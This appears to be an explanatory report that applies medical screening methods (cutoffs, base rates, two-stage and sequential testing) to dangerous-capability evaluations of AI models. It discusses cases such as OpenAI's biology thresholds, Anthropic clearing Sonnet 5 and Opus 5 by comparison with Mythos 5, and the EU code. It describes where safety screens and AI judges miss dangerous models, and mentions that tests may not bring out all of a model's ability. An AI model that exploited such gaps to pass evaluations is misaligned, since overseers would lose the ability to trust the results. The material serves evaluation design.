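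Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone whose probability of disease exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%, should then have the full assessment. At a base rate of 1%, the slope should be 99 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.1. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, that means lowering the cutoff until finding one more case would add about 1,000 false alarms. The cutoff in that example was too high by this standard, since 0.2% of the people the screen cleared had the disease.

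At a base rate of 30%, the same costs give a slope of (0.7 ÷ 0.3) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.002. The curve is that flat only near its top right corner, where nearly everybody tests positive.

Health services already adjust the cutoff to the base rate. Whyte and Sun (2025), in *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)*, mention that England's clinical guidance body recommends urgent investigation of people with bowel symptoms at a cutoff of 10 µg/g. England's screening programme, which tests people regardless of symptoms, was then using 120 µg/g for the same test and disease.

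The costs are hard to quantify. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors have rarely used the threshold model because its results look implausibly far from their practice. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' version, the benefit of treatment depends on how much of the disease's harm it prevents, and patients can give the harms of treatment more or less weight than the harms of the disease. C_FN is therefore smaller than the full harm of the disease if early treatment prevents only part of that harm.

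### How colonoscopy capacity set the cutoffs

The Netherlands and England chose cutoffs well above those their experts preferred, because they did not have enough colonoscopy capacity. *Cutoff value determines the performance of a semi-quantitative immunochemical faecal occult blood* (van Rossum, van Rijn and colleagues, 2009) reports a Dutch trial that offered a colonoscopy to everyone above 50 ng/ml, and estimates what higher cutoffs would have missed. A cutoff of 200 ng/ml would have halved the number of colonoscopies but missed four of the 28 cancers. The paper recommends 75 ng/ml (15 µg/g) where capacity is sufficient, and up to 200 ng/ml (40 µg/g) where it is not.

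The Dutch national programme began in 2014 with a cutoff of 15 µg/g. *Socioeconomic differences in participation and diagnostic yield within the Dutch national colorectal* (van der Meulen, Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues, 2022) reports that more people took part than planned and more of them tested positive. Referrals soon exceeded the number of colonoscopies that hospitals could perform, so halfway through the year the programme raised the cutoff to 47 µg/g, although the value of finding a cancer had not changed.

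Kooyker, Toes‐Zoutendijk and colleagues (2020), in *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program*, compared people screened before and after the change. In the first round, 10.1% tested positive at the lower cutoff and 6.3% at the higher one, and the programme found 6.0 and 4.8 cancers per 1,000 participants. The lower cutoff produced about 32 more positive results for each additional cancer found. Two years later both groups took the test again at a cutoff of 47 µg/g, and the gap halved, with totals of 7.5 and 6.9 cancers per 1,000 over the two rounds. After adjustment for the groups' different ages, the remaining difference in cancers was small enough to be due to chance. However, the programme still found significantly more cancers and advanced precancerous growths combined in the group that started at the lower cutoff.

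England, by contrast, is lowering its cutoff from 120 to 80 µg/g, a change it announced in January 2026 and plans to complete by March 2028. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers with more sensitive screening* reports that eight services that adopted the new cutoff early found more than 60 additional cancers.

Whyte and Sun had estimated the effects of the change for the government. Each year, about 37,000 more people would test positive, an increase of 36%, and about 28,300 of them would attend a follow-up examination, usually a colonoscopy. Some people need more than one, so there would be about 42,800 more colonoscopies. These examinations would find 663 more cancers and 2,017 more high-risk polyps, and would cause about 49 more cases of bleeding or perforation.

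England is therefore examining 43 more people for each additional cancer it finds. At the old cutoff the average was between 12 and 13, but people who score between 80 and 120 µg/g are less likely to have cancer than people who score higher. The same estimates allow a calculation for further reductions:

| Reduction in cutoff | More people examined each year | More cancers found | People examined per additional cancer |
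|---|---|---|---|
| 120 to 80 µg/g | 28,341 | 663 | 43 |
| 80 to 60 µg/g | 25,025 | 331 | 76 |
| 60 to 40 µg/g | 46,250 | 3,477 | 13 |
| 40 to 20 µg/g | 123,287 | 1,325 | 93 |
| 80 to 20 µg/g in total | 194,562 | 5,133 | 38 |

The figures for single steps are unreliable because Whyte and Sun took the number of cancers at low cutoffs from a pilot study with only 73 cancers, 21 of which had readings between 40 and 60 µg/g. With more data, the cost per cancer would probably rise steadily as the cutoff fell.

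The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the four UK governments, regards 20 µg/g as the best cutoff. By these estimates, lowering the cutoff from 80 to 20 µg/g would require 38 examinations for each additional cancer found, slightly fewer than the 43 that England has just accepted. If only the value of finding a cancer mattered, England would have no reason to stop at 80.

It stopped there because reaching 20 µg/g would mean examining about 301,000 people a year, nearly four times as many as at 120. The UK National Screening Committee's *Note of the meeting held on the 29 June 2018* (2018) records a recommendation for "an adjustable threshold with an aim to move to 20ug/g, when capacity allows". Scotland had already set up a monitoring system so that it could adjust its own cutoff to the number of colonoscopies available. Cancer Research UK's *Quality improvements and future optimisation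 of bowel cancer screening* confirms that 20 µg/g was still the goal eight years later, when Scotland and Wales used 80 µg/g and Northern Ireland 120. When the UK National Screening Committee announced the English change in *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented in line with UK NSC recommendation* (2026), it explained that a phased introduction would give screening centres time to recruit staff.

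*Optimising Bowel Cancer Screening* (Whyte, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the economic analysis behind the 2018 advice, shows the effect of capacity most directly. It holds the value of a year of healthy life at £20,000 and varies the number of colonoscopies available for people who test positive.

| Colonoscopies available each year | Most cost-effective cutoff | Ages screened | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
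| 50,000 | 161 µg/g | 51–65 | 2 years |
| 70,000 | 153 µg/g | 50–70 | 2 years |
| 90,000 | 124 µg/g | 50–74 | 2 years |
| No limit | 20 µg/g | 50–74 | 1 year |

Some of the extra capacity went into screening more people and, in the last row, screening them more often, rather than lowering the cutoff. Still, the best cutoff fell from 161 to 20 µg/g while the value placed on a life stayed the same.

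The expected-cost rule can account for capacity through C_FP. People who screen positive share colonoscopy appointments with patients who have symptoms and people under surveillance after earlier findings. When every appointment is taken, an unnecessary colonoscopy delays someone else's, so C_FP includes that delay as well as the procedure itself. Training more specialists lowers C_FP and therefore the best cutoff.

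### What the two errors cost in AI testing

In the worst case, a miss in AI testing lets somebody use a model to kill people, and almost all of that harm falls on people outside the company. Smaller failures can also harm outsiders, as the break-in at Hugging Face did.

A miss may also be harder to correct than in bowel screening, where people repeat the test after two years. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

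As in medicine, C_FN should include only the harm that a correct result would have prevented. Detecting a capability prevents less harm if attackers can easily bypass the safeguards or get the same help from a competitor's model.

Most of the harm from a false alarm falls on the developer and its customers. The developer pays for expert assessment and may lose sales while it waits. If it adds safeguards, customers get a model that refuses some legitimate requests.

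The developer also chooses the cutoff, and has a reason to set it too high. Suppose that a miss does society 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, but that the developer bears only 1% of the harm from a miss and all of the harm from a false alarm. For the developer, a miss is then only ten times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, the best slope is about 10 for the developer and about 0.1 for society. On the Danish curve, the developer's slope gives a cutoff of around 600 ng/ml, which misses more than a third of cancers, and society's gives one below 40 ng/ml, which misses about a tenth or fewer. Liability, regulation and concern for reputation or for the public can all narrow the gap. In bowel screening, by contrast, a public committee recommends the cutoff, and the health service itself pays to treat the cancers it finds late.

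#### When to skip the full assessment

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what a positive result leads to. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease, for a doctor who could withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

A developer that has seen a model's automated scores faces the same three options. In an invented example, a missed capability costs $1 billion, unnecessary safeguards cost $10 million, and an expert assessment with the sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.98 used earlier costs $500,000. The assessment is worthwhile if the probability that the model has the capability is between about 0.07% and 16%. At 16%, applying safeguards at once costs $8.4 million on average, because they are unnecessary 84% of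 the time. Assessing first costs about the same, mostly because the experts would miss one capable model in 20.

If the assessment cost $5 million, the range would shrink to about 0.5% to 8%. The case for acting on the automated scores alone, as OpenAI did when it treated Astra as High in biology, is therefore stronger when experts are slow or expensive.

### How OpenAI sets and publishes its cutoffs

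OpenAI publishes some of its cutoffs as numbers, including the indicative thresholds for Astra's biology evaluations, so anyone can check whether a model scored above them and notice if OpenAI changes them for the next model.

The virology cutoff of 31% corresponds to a strong expert's score, which makes it a natural reference point for a test of expert knowledge. But it does not account for the base rate or for how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. If the chance that a new model has the capability rose from 1% to 30%, the expected-cost rule would call for a slope about 40 times flatter, and so for a much lower cutoff. A developer may have a further reason to lower the cutoff if its tests do not bring out everything a model can do.

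OpenAI's rule of caution for cases it cannot rule out implies that a miss is worse than a false alarm, but it doesn't specify whether a miss is ten times worse or 10,000 times worse.

England's published estimates are detailed enough for an outsider to calculate that the new cutoff requires 43 more examinations for each additional cancer found. The same calculation for the virology test would require knowing how often models that score just below 31% turn out to be dangerous, and a handful of models is too few to estimate this. A developer could still state how much worse it considers missing a dangerous model than
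 running an unnecessary second test, or say what cutoff it would use if experts were plentiful, as the UK committee does with its goal of 20 µg/g.

### The harm done by false alarms

Setting the cutoff as low as possible would reduce misses, which could be very harmful, but the extra false alarms would also do harm, some of it to safety. Delaying a release keeps a useful model from everyone, including people who would use it to find and repair security flaws. Needless restrictions in biology affect vaccine researchers as well as the rare person planning an attack. Staff who have seen many false alarms may also take the next alarm less seriously.

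Experts have limited time, so sending them more models can make the full assessment worse. Suppose a lower cutoff raises the screen's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.90, but experts then have twice as many models to examine and spend half as long on each. If the sensitivity of their assessment falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the combined sensitivity drops from 0.76 to 0.72, and the lower cutoff catches fewer dangerous models than the higher one. These figures are invented, but lack of time did limit the AI Security Institute's testing of Astra.

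These harms are a reason not to set the cutoff too low, but a weaker one when a high score leads to expert review than when it leads directly to restrictions. A developer releases only a few major models a year, so even a very low cutoff would send experts only a few more models, whereas England's change sends hospitals 28,000 more people. A false alarm that experts clear within weeks costs some money and causes a short delay. If the model is restricted without further investigation, mistaken restrictions may remain for as long as it is in service.

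## Base rates and when a cheap screen is worth having

Whether a screen is worth running depends largely on the base rate, even with a well-chosen cutoff. The base rate also determines how much anyone can trust the results.

### How predictive values change with the base rate

The screen in the first example had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Its predictive values vary greatly between groups with different base rates:

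| Base rate | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | True cases among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 99.98% | 1 in 4,700 |
| 1% | 14% | 99.8% | 1 in 470 |
| 10% | 64% | 97.7% | 1 in 44 |
| 40% | 91% | 87.7% | 1 in 8 |
| 70% | 97% | 67.1% | 1 in 3 |

The pattern is easier to follow in odds. A positive result on this test multiplies the odds of disease by 16 (0.80 ÷ 0.05), and a negative result divides them by 4.75 (0.95 ÷ 0.20), whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, the odds start at 1:99 and a positive result raises them to 16:99, a 14% probability of disease. At 40%, they start at 2:3 and a positive result raises them to 32:3, a 91% probability.

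Two-stage testing suits rare diseases better than common ones, unless the screen is extremely sensitive. When a disease is rare, most of the screen's errors are false alarms, which the full assessment can correct. Misses make up a larger share of the errors when the disease is more common, and they go uncorrected because people who screen negative don't get the full assessment.

*Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained* (Bouttell and Hawkins, 2021) describes D-dimer, a blood test doctors use to decide who needs a CT scan for a blood clot in the lung. The test is a poor way to confirm a clot, because about half of the people without one test positive. But it is useful for ruling one out. In a group where 22% of patients have a clot, more than 99% of negative results are correct, which requires a sensitivity of at least 98%. In the same group, about 94% of negative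 results from the screen in the table would be correct.

### When screening beats assessing everyone

Let c₁ be the cost of the screen, c₂ the cost of the full assessment and L the cost of a miss (the C_FN of the expected-cost rule). Suppose for simplicity that the full assessment finds every true case. Giving it to everyone then costs c₂ per person or model. Screening first costs c₁ for each, plus c₂ for those who test positive, plus L for each true case that the screen wrongly clears. Screening is cheaper on average when

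c₁ + P(positive) × c₂ + base rate × (1 − Se₁) × L < c₂.

Subtracting P(positive) × c₂ from both sides leaves

c₁ + base rate × (1 − Se₁) × L < P(negative) × c₂.

The right-hand side is the saving from doing fewer full assessments, and the left-hand side is the added burden of running screens and missing cases. P(negative) is the share who screen negative, rightly or wrongly, and equals base rate × (1 − Se₁) + (1 − base rate) × Sp₁. If the full assessment also misses some cases, screening first adds fewer misses, so the term with L shrinks.

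In a hypothetical AI example, a screen of automated evaluations costs $20,000 per model and an expert assessment costs $500,000. The screen has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. At a base rate of 10%, 83% of models test negative and skip the expert assessment, which saves an average of $415,000 per model, or $395,000 after paying for the screen. But 2% of all models are dangerous and test negative, so screening is worthwhile only if a miss costs less than $395,000 ÷ 0.02, or about $20 million. At a base rate of 40%, the break-even cost of a miss falls to about $3.6 million, because the screen clears fewer models and a larger share of those it clears are dangerous.

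Screening is better than not testing at all when the harm it prevents, base rate × Se₁ × L, exceeds the cost of the screens and the full assessments that follow. The table gives both limits.

| Base rate | Models that skip the full assessment | Screening beats testing nothing if a miss costs more than | Screening beats assessing every model if a miss costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | $88 million | $2.1 billion |
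| 1% | 89% | $9.2 million | $213 million |
| 10% | 83% | $1.3 million | $20 million |
| 40% | 62% | $0.7 million | $3.6 million |

The range in which screening is the best choice narrows as the base rate rises. If a miss costs $1 billion, as in the earlier example of skipping the full assessment, a developer should screen first only if fewer than about one in 470 models has the capability. Otherwise it should send every model to the experts.

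Lowering the cutoff can make screening worthwhile even when misses cost more. Suppose a lower cutoff raised sensitivity to 0.95 and reduced specificity to 0.60. At a base rate of 10%, screening would be cheaper than assessing every model as long as each miss cost less than about $50 million, even though the experts would still assess nearly half of the models.

Health services ask whether to screen at all before they compare screening methods. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), written for the World Health Organization, contains the best-known list of criteria. Several of them concern what follows a positive result, and call for an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. In the formula, these conditions affect L, which counts only preventable harm. A developer that has no effective safeguards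 to add and does not intend to delay the release therefore has no reason to run a screen at any base rate.

### When full assessments are scarce

The break-even formula assumes that anyone willing to pay can have as many full assessments as they want. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, many laboratories were doing as many PCR tests as they could. Bouttell and Hawkins modelled what a rapid test could add in that situation if only people who tested positive on it went on to PCR. They compared a real rapid test, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95.9%, with a hypothetical one with those figures swapped. They assumed that 5% of people were infected and that PCR was always right.

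For a laboratory that can do 1,000 PCR tests, their results work out as follows:

| First test | People tested before PCR capacity runs out | Infections found | Infections the first test missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | – |
| Sensitive (95.9%), unspecific (50%) | 1,900 | 92 | 4 |
| Specific (95.9%), insensitive (50%) | 15,600 | 391 | 391 |

The specific test misses half of the infected people who take it, yet it leads to more than four times as many diagnoses as the sensitive one. Of the people who go on to PCR, 39% are infected with the specific test, compared with 9% with the sensitive test. Most of the infected people the specific test misses would never have had a PCR test anyway. Bouttell and Hawkins add that a false negative can still do harm if it changes someone's behavior.

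A laboratory with enough PCR tests for everyone has more reason to prefer the sensitive test, which still saves 48% of the PCR tests and misses only 4% of infections. The specific test saves 94% of the PCR tests but misses half of the infections.

The specific test's advantage also depends on having many people waiting to be tested. It finds 25 infections for every 1,000 people who take it, so about 3,700 people must be waiting for it to match the 92 infections found with the sensitive test. With only 1,900 waiting, it would find 48, slightly fewer than the laboratory would find by giving PCR tests to 1,000 of them at random. The advantage also shrinks as the base rate rises. At a base rate of 5%, the specific test multiplies the number of infections found per PCR test by 7.8, but at 40% it only slightly more than doubles it.

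### Is AI testing short of capacity?

Experts who can test AI models are scarce. METR had 35 staff in the summer of 2026. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organization could raise the money to grow but could not find enough qualified people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000.

Outside testers also have little time with each model. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some of them say they now get days before a release instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

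Developers have begun to give outsiders more access. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

The screen is becoming expensive as well. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. If a developer bought 20 of them and used the test on ten models, the flaws alone would add $100,000 to $200,000 per model to c₁.

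These shortages differ from the shortage of PCR tests in ways that affect the choice of screen. An infection continues while a laboratory is busy, but a developer can postpone a release until experts are free. The developer also decides how much time and access the experts get. Bouttell and Hawkins mention a third possibility, in which capacity can grow only in the medium or long term, and this probably describes expert testing of AI best.

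A single developer also has few models to screen. Suppose it has ten candidates a year and enough experts for four full assessments, or 2.5 models per assessment. With the two tests in the COVID-19 example, the specific test outperforms the sensitive one only when there are more than about 3.7 people per PCR test. The sensitive screen would therefore direct the experts to more of the dangerous models. A low score also has more serious consequences here, because the developer may rely on it to release the model without stronger safeguards.

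An organisation like METR is more like the overloaded laboratory. It could usefully examine many companies' models and cannot delay their release. It can therefore reasonably concentrate on the models most likely to be dangerous, as long as nobody treats the others as cleared.

### Where a base rate comes from

The Danish base rate for bowel screening, about 0.5%, comes from more than half a million people who took the same test. Cancer registries supply similar figures for whole countries, by age and sex. Participants change little from one year to the next, so last year's rate is a good guide to this year's.

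An AI developer has at most a few dozen related models to learn from. Suppose it has thoroughly assessed 20 of them and none had the capability. Even if each model had a 14% chance of having it, there would be about a 5% chance that all 20 lacked it. The record is therefore consistent with a base rate of 0.1%, but also with one of 14%. In the invented example, screening is better than assessing every model at the lower rate if a miss costs less than $2.1 billion, but at the higher rate only if it costs less than about $14 million.

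The next model will probably also be more capable than the previous 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence that public models are quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. When ability rises with each release, the share of past models with a capability understates the chance that the next one will have it. The base rate for new frontier models could go from near zero to near one within a few releases.

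Once the base rate for a capability is near one, the developer can stop screening for it and apply safeguards to every new model. Anthropic already does something like this for known chemical and biological weapons. It says it is hard to be sure whether its recent models give significant help to people with basic technical training, but it treats them as if they do.

### Clearing a model by comparison with a stronger one

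When a model may not yet have a capability, Anthropic often reasons from a stronger model it has already assessed. Its policy allows it to skip laborious tests, such as uplift trials, when a new model does not advance the company's capability frontier. In mid-2026 that frontier was Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then released two other models after only part of the usual testing: Claude Sonnet 5, from a cheaper and less capable line, and Claude Opus 5, from the line between Sonnet and Mythos. The *System Card* for each model (Anthropic, 2026) describes which tests Anthropic ran and which it left out.

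| | Sonnet 5 (30 June 2026) | Opus 5 (24 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for biological weapons | Automated evaluations | Automated evaluations and a small protein-design trial |
| Left out | Expert red-teaming, uplift trials, red-teaming for chemical weapons | The same |
| Evidence on automating AI research | Automated tasks | Automated tasks, an index of overall capability, staff experience, internal measures of research speed |
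| Stronger or similar model used for comparison | Opus 4.8 for new biological weapons, Mythos 5 for AI research | Mythos 5 |

The reasoning is that if the older model lacks a capability, and the new one is no better in the relevant field, then the new one lacks it too. Either premise can be wrong, so

P(new model has the capability) ≤ P(older model has it) + P(new model is better in the relevant field).

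If the two probabilities on the right are 2% and 1%, for example, the new model's prior probability is at most 3%.

Anthropic's assessment of Sonnet 5's AI research capability is a good example of this reasoning. Anthropic had already concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace Anthropic's research staff and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. Sonnet 5 scored lower than Mythos 5 on all five automated research tasks that Anthropic reported, often by a wide margin. Anthropic therefore applied the Mythos 5 conclusion to Sonnet 5 without running a new staff survey or calculating Sonnet 5's capability index.

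The comparison was closer for new biological weapons. The relevant capability is replacing the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise need. Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and drew the same conclusion about both. But Sonnet 5 mostly did better than Opus 4.8 on one of the two automated tests for this capability, which involved predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly.

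A lower score does not always mean less ability. On one virology task, Sonnet 5 scored 0.79, slightly below the older Opus 4.7's 0.82. Anthropic did not regard this as a real decline and attributed it partly to Sonnet 5 skipping small steps that the marking scheme rewarded. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that small differences in score are weak evidence for ranking two models.

#### When the new model scores as high

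Opus 5 was a harder case for the method because it matched or beat Mythos 5 on much of the biology testing. It scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions with images, against 0.56 for Mythos 5, and did at least as well under every condition of the virus-shell test. It was also slightly better at modelling and designing RNA sequences from scratch, but slightly worse on most measures when it could study earlier attempts.

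Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 was stronger overall, relying partly on a trial that was closer to real research. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 made one attempt and delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts, at different effort settings. In one, it stopped trying to tell the two proteins apart and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced none. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tended to get stuck checking its own work.

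Three runs are very few. If both models had the same one-in-three chance of finishing, Mythos 5 would succeed in its only run and Opus 5 would fail in both of its runs about 15% of the time. The trial also used an early version of Opus 5, and better instructions might have stopped the endless checking. Still, the runs show that a model can fail at a long project despite high scores on short tasks, which is a reason to run more such trials before leaving out the experts.

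Anthropic handled AI research differently. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the company's capability index and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error, and Opus 5 did better on three of the six automated tasks. Anthropic therefore could not argue that Opus 5 must be below the threshold because it was the weaker model. It relied mainly on the experience of its staff, who had used Opus 5 extensively in their own work and found it far from able to replace them.

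The models ranked differently again in cybersecurity. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5 produced 132 complete attacks, Opus 5 produced 99, and Opus 4.8 produced two. A model's overall rank is therefore a poor guide to its rank in any one field. Automated tests that nearly every new model passes do not help rank them.

The break-even formula roughly shows when the comparison is enough. If a clearly weaker model has a 0.1% chance of having the capability, the screen in the invented example is a sensible substitute for experts unless a miss would cost more than $2.1 billion. If a model that matches the frontier has a 10% chance, the limit falls to $20 million. That limit is very low for a capability that could help someone kill many people, though Anthropic's existing safeguards against known biological weapons would prevent some of the harm.

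#### When the older model's clearance is wrong

When a developer clears models by comparing them with an older model, any error in assessing the older model carries over to each of them. If experts missed a capability in Mythos 5, the developer could wrongly clear a weaker model that also had it, and comparing more models with Mythos 5 would not reveal the error.

Outsiders may be unable to check the original conclusion. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal information. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers cannot work through the evidence behind them.

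A conclusion can also go out of date. In July, Anthropic's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. By the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. A developer could not safely use the earlier clearances to clear a new model in December, though they may have been right at the time.

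#### The European rule

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a rule based on this kind of comparison. The code's safety chapter is meant for the few companies that make the most advanced models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the code, illustrates the rule with a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and can show that Opus, the largest, is safe.

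Under the code, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if three conditions are met. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. And the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer also has to leave a margin for measurement error. A model that qualifies does not need independent outside evaluation.

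With Mythos 5 as the reference, Sonnet 5 would meet the scoring condition on the AI research tasks. Opus 5 would meet it only if its higher scores counted as minor gains.

The code is less strict about the reference model. A model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full risk assessment if there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Any later model must have gone through the assessment. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it had skipped. That is a long time at the current pace of releases, since Anthropic published the system cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 24 days apart.

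## Sequential and multi-stage tests in statistics

Every screen described so far has a fixed length, so a model answers all the questions before anyone compares its score with the cutoff. Some of those questions may be unnecessary, because the early answers are sometimes enough to decide the result. In the 1940s, statisticians working on factory inspection and on blood tests for military recruits published schemes in which the early results determine how much more testing to do.

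### Wald's sequential test

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model succeeds at a task such as breaking into a practice server. The tester would tolerate a success rate of 5% but considers 20% dangerous. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gave a way to check the evidence after every attempt.

The check uses a likelihood ratio: the probability of the results so far if the true rate is 20%, divided by their probability if it is 5%. Wald's test, known as the sequential probability ratio test, works like this:

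1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each success, multiply the ratio by 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4. After each failure, multiply it by 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.842.
3. Stop with a positive result if the ratio reaches an upper bound, and with a negative result if it falls to a lower bound. Otherwise make another attempt.

The bounds depend on the error rates the tester will accept. In a companion paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald left that choice to the investigator, who should consider what each error costs. For a 5% false-alarm rate and a 1% miss rate, the bounds are

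upper bound = (1 − miss rate) ÷ false-alarm rate = 0.99 ÷ 0.05 = 19.8

lower bound = miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate) = 0.01 ÷ 0.95 = 0.0105.

The test ends as positive after three straight successes, which raise the ratio to 64, and as negative after 27 straight failures. One success cancels out about eight failures, so a model that succeeds once needs 35 failures for a negative result.

The bounds control the errors because any series of results that reaches the upper bound of 19.8 is at least 19.8 times as probable for a dangerous model as for a tolerable one. A tolerable model therefore reaches that bound at most about one time in 20. By the same reasoning, the lower bound limits misses to about 1%.

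A fixed-length test with the same error limits needs 76 attempts and counts eight or more successes as positive. Wald's test needs about 47 attempts on average if the true success rate is 5%, and about 25 if it is 20%. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer attempts on average at those two success rates. However, Wald's test has no maximum length, and it takes longest when the true success rate is between the two, averaging about 70 attempts at 11%.

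All these figures assume that the success rate stays constant and that the result of one attempt does not affect the next.

### Double sampling of factory lots

Factories had a similar problem with batches of parts, or lots, that were too large to inspect in full. Dodge and Romig's *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) contains sampling plans that the Bell telephone companies used. In a double sampling plan, an inspector draws a random sample and counts the defective pieces. If there are few, the lot passes. If there are many, the inspector checks every remaining piece and replaces the bad ones. If the count falls in between, the inspector draws a second sample and decides based on the combined count.

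In one of their examples, a lot of 1,000 pieces passes if the first sample contains at most one defect and gets a full inspection if the sample contains more than seven. If it contains two to seven, the inspector draws a second sample, and the lot passes if the two samples together contain no more than seven defects. A lot in which 5% of the pieces are defective has a 10% chance of passing: 5.8% on the first sample and 4.2% on the second. The second chance to pass therefore adds to the risk of missing a bad lot, and the sample sizes have to allow for it.

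Dodge and Romig found that double sampling usually reduced the number of inspections by 10% to 50% compared with single sampling. They warned that the cost of interrupting work to draw a second sample could cancel out the saving.

The tester in the earlier example could use a double-sampling plan too. The model first makes 40 attempts. Two or fewer successes count as negative, six or more count as positive, and three to five lead to another 40 attempts. The result is then positive if there are eight or more successes across all 80 attempts. This plan has a false-alarm rate of 4.6% and a miss rate of 1.2%.

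| Plan | Average attempts at a 5% success rate | At 11% | At 20% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Double sampling | 52 | 62 | 46 | 80 |
| Wald's test | 47 | 70 | 25 | None |

In clear cases, double sampling is less efficient than Wald's test, but it is easier to schedule because the tester knows in advance that there will be either 40 or 80 attempts. It suits tests that are awkward to stop and restart, such as sessions with visiting experts.

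Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect, which makes full inspection a perfect second stage. They also noted that sampling may be unsuitable for vital characteristics when inspecting every piece is feasible. AI testers can neither try every possible task nor count on noticing every dangerous ability.

### Pooled blood tests

During the Second World War, the United States tested draftees for syphilis. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears all of them, and after a positive result the laboratory tests each man's blood separately.

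If each pool contains blood from k men and a proportion p of men are infected,

expected tests per person = 1/k + 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The term 1/k is each man's share of the pooled test. The rest is the probability that his pool contains at least one infected man, in which case he needs a test of his own. At p = 1% and k = 11, the total is 0.091 + 0.105, or about 0.20. For 1,100 men, the laboratory would run 100 pooled tests and about 115 individual ones.

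The saving shrinks as the disease becomes more common, because more pools test positive. Dorfman calculated that at a prevalence of 15% the best pools contain three men and save 28% of the tests. At 30%, pooling saves only 1%.

Dorfman set aside errors in the test and assumed that infected blood would still test positive after dilution. But pooling can dilute HIV antibodies until the test no longer detects them, as Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Statistical Solution to Testing the Blood Supply for HIV* explains. Zenios and Wein therefore built a model to choose the pool size and the test's cutoff together.

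AI models can't be mixed and tested together, but a developer looking for rare cases of dangerous help could pool transcripts of conversations. An AI judge would read several transcripts at once, and only those in flagged batches would be reread individually. Dilution would be a concern here too, since the judge might overlook one bad exchange in a long batch, and a miss would clear the whole batch.

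### How much early stopping saves in AI evaluation

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied sequential methods to the recorded answers of 206 models that work with images and text. Stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 percentage points cut the number of questions by 80%.

They also tried a rule that resembles a screen, discarding any model as soon as it was clearly below 60 points and measuring the others to within two points. It discarded 86 models early and used 30% of the questions, compared with 50% when they measured every model to that precision.

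The method usually saved at least 60% of the questions when two models' scores differed by more than two points, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of such methods, reaches the same conclusion about close models. A developer should therefore expect a model near the cutoff to need almost as much testing as before. The developer can use the questions saved on clear cases to give borderline models more attempts.

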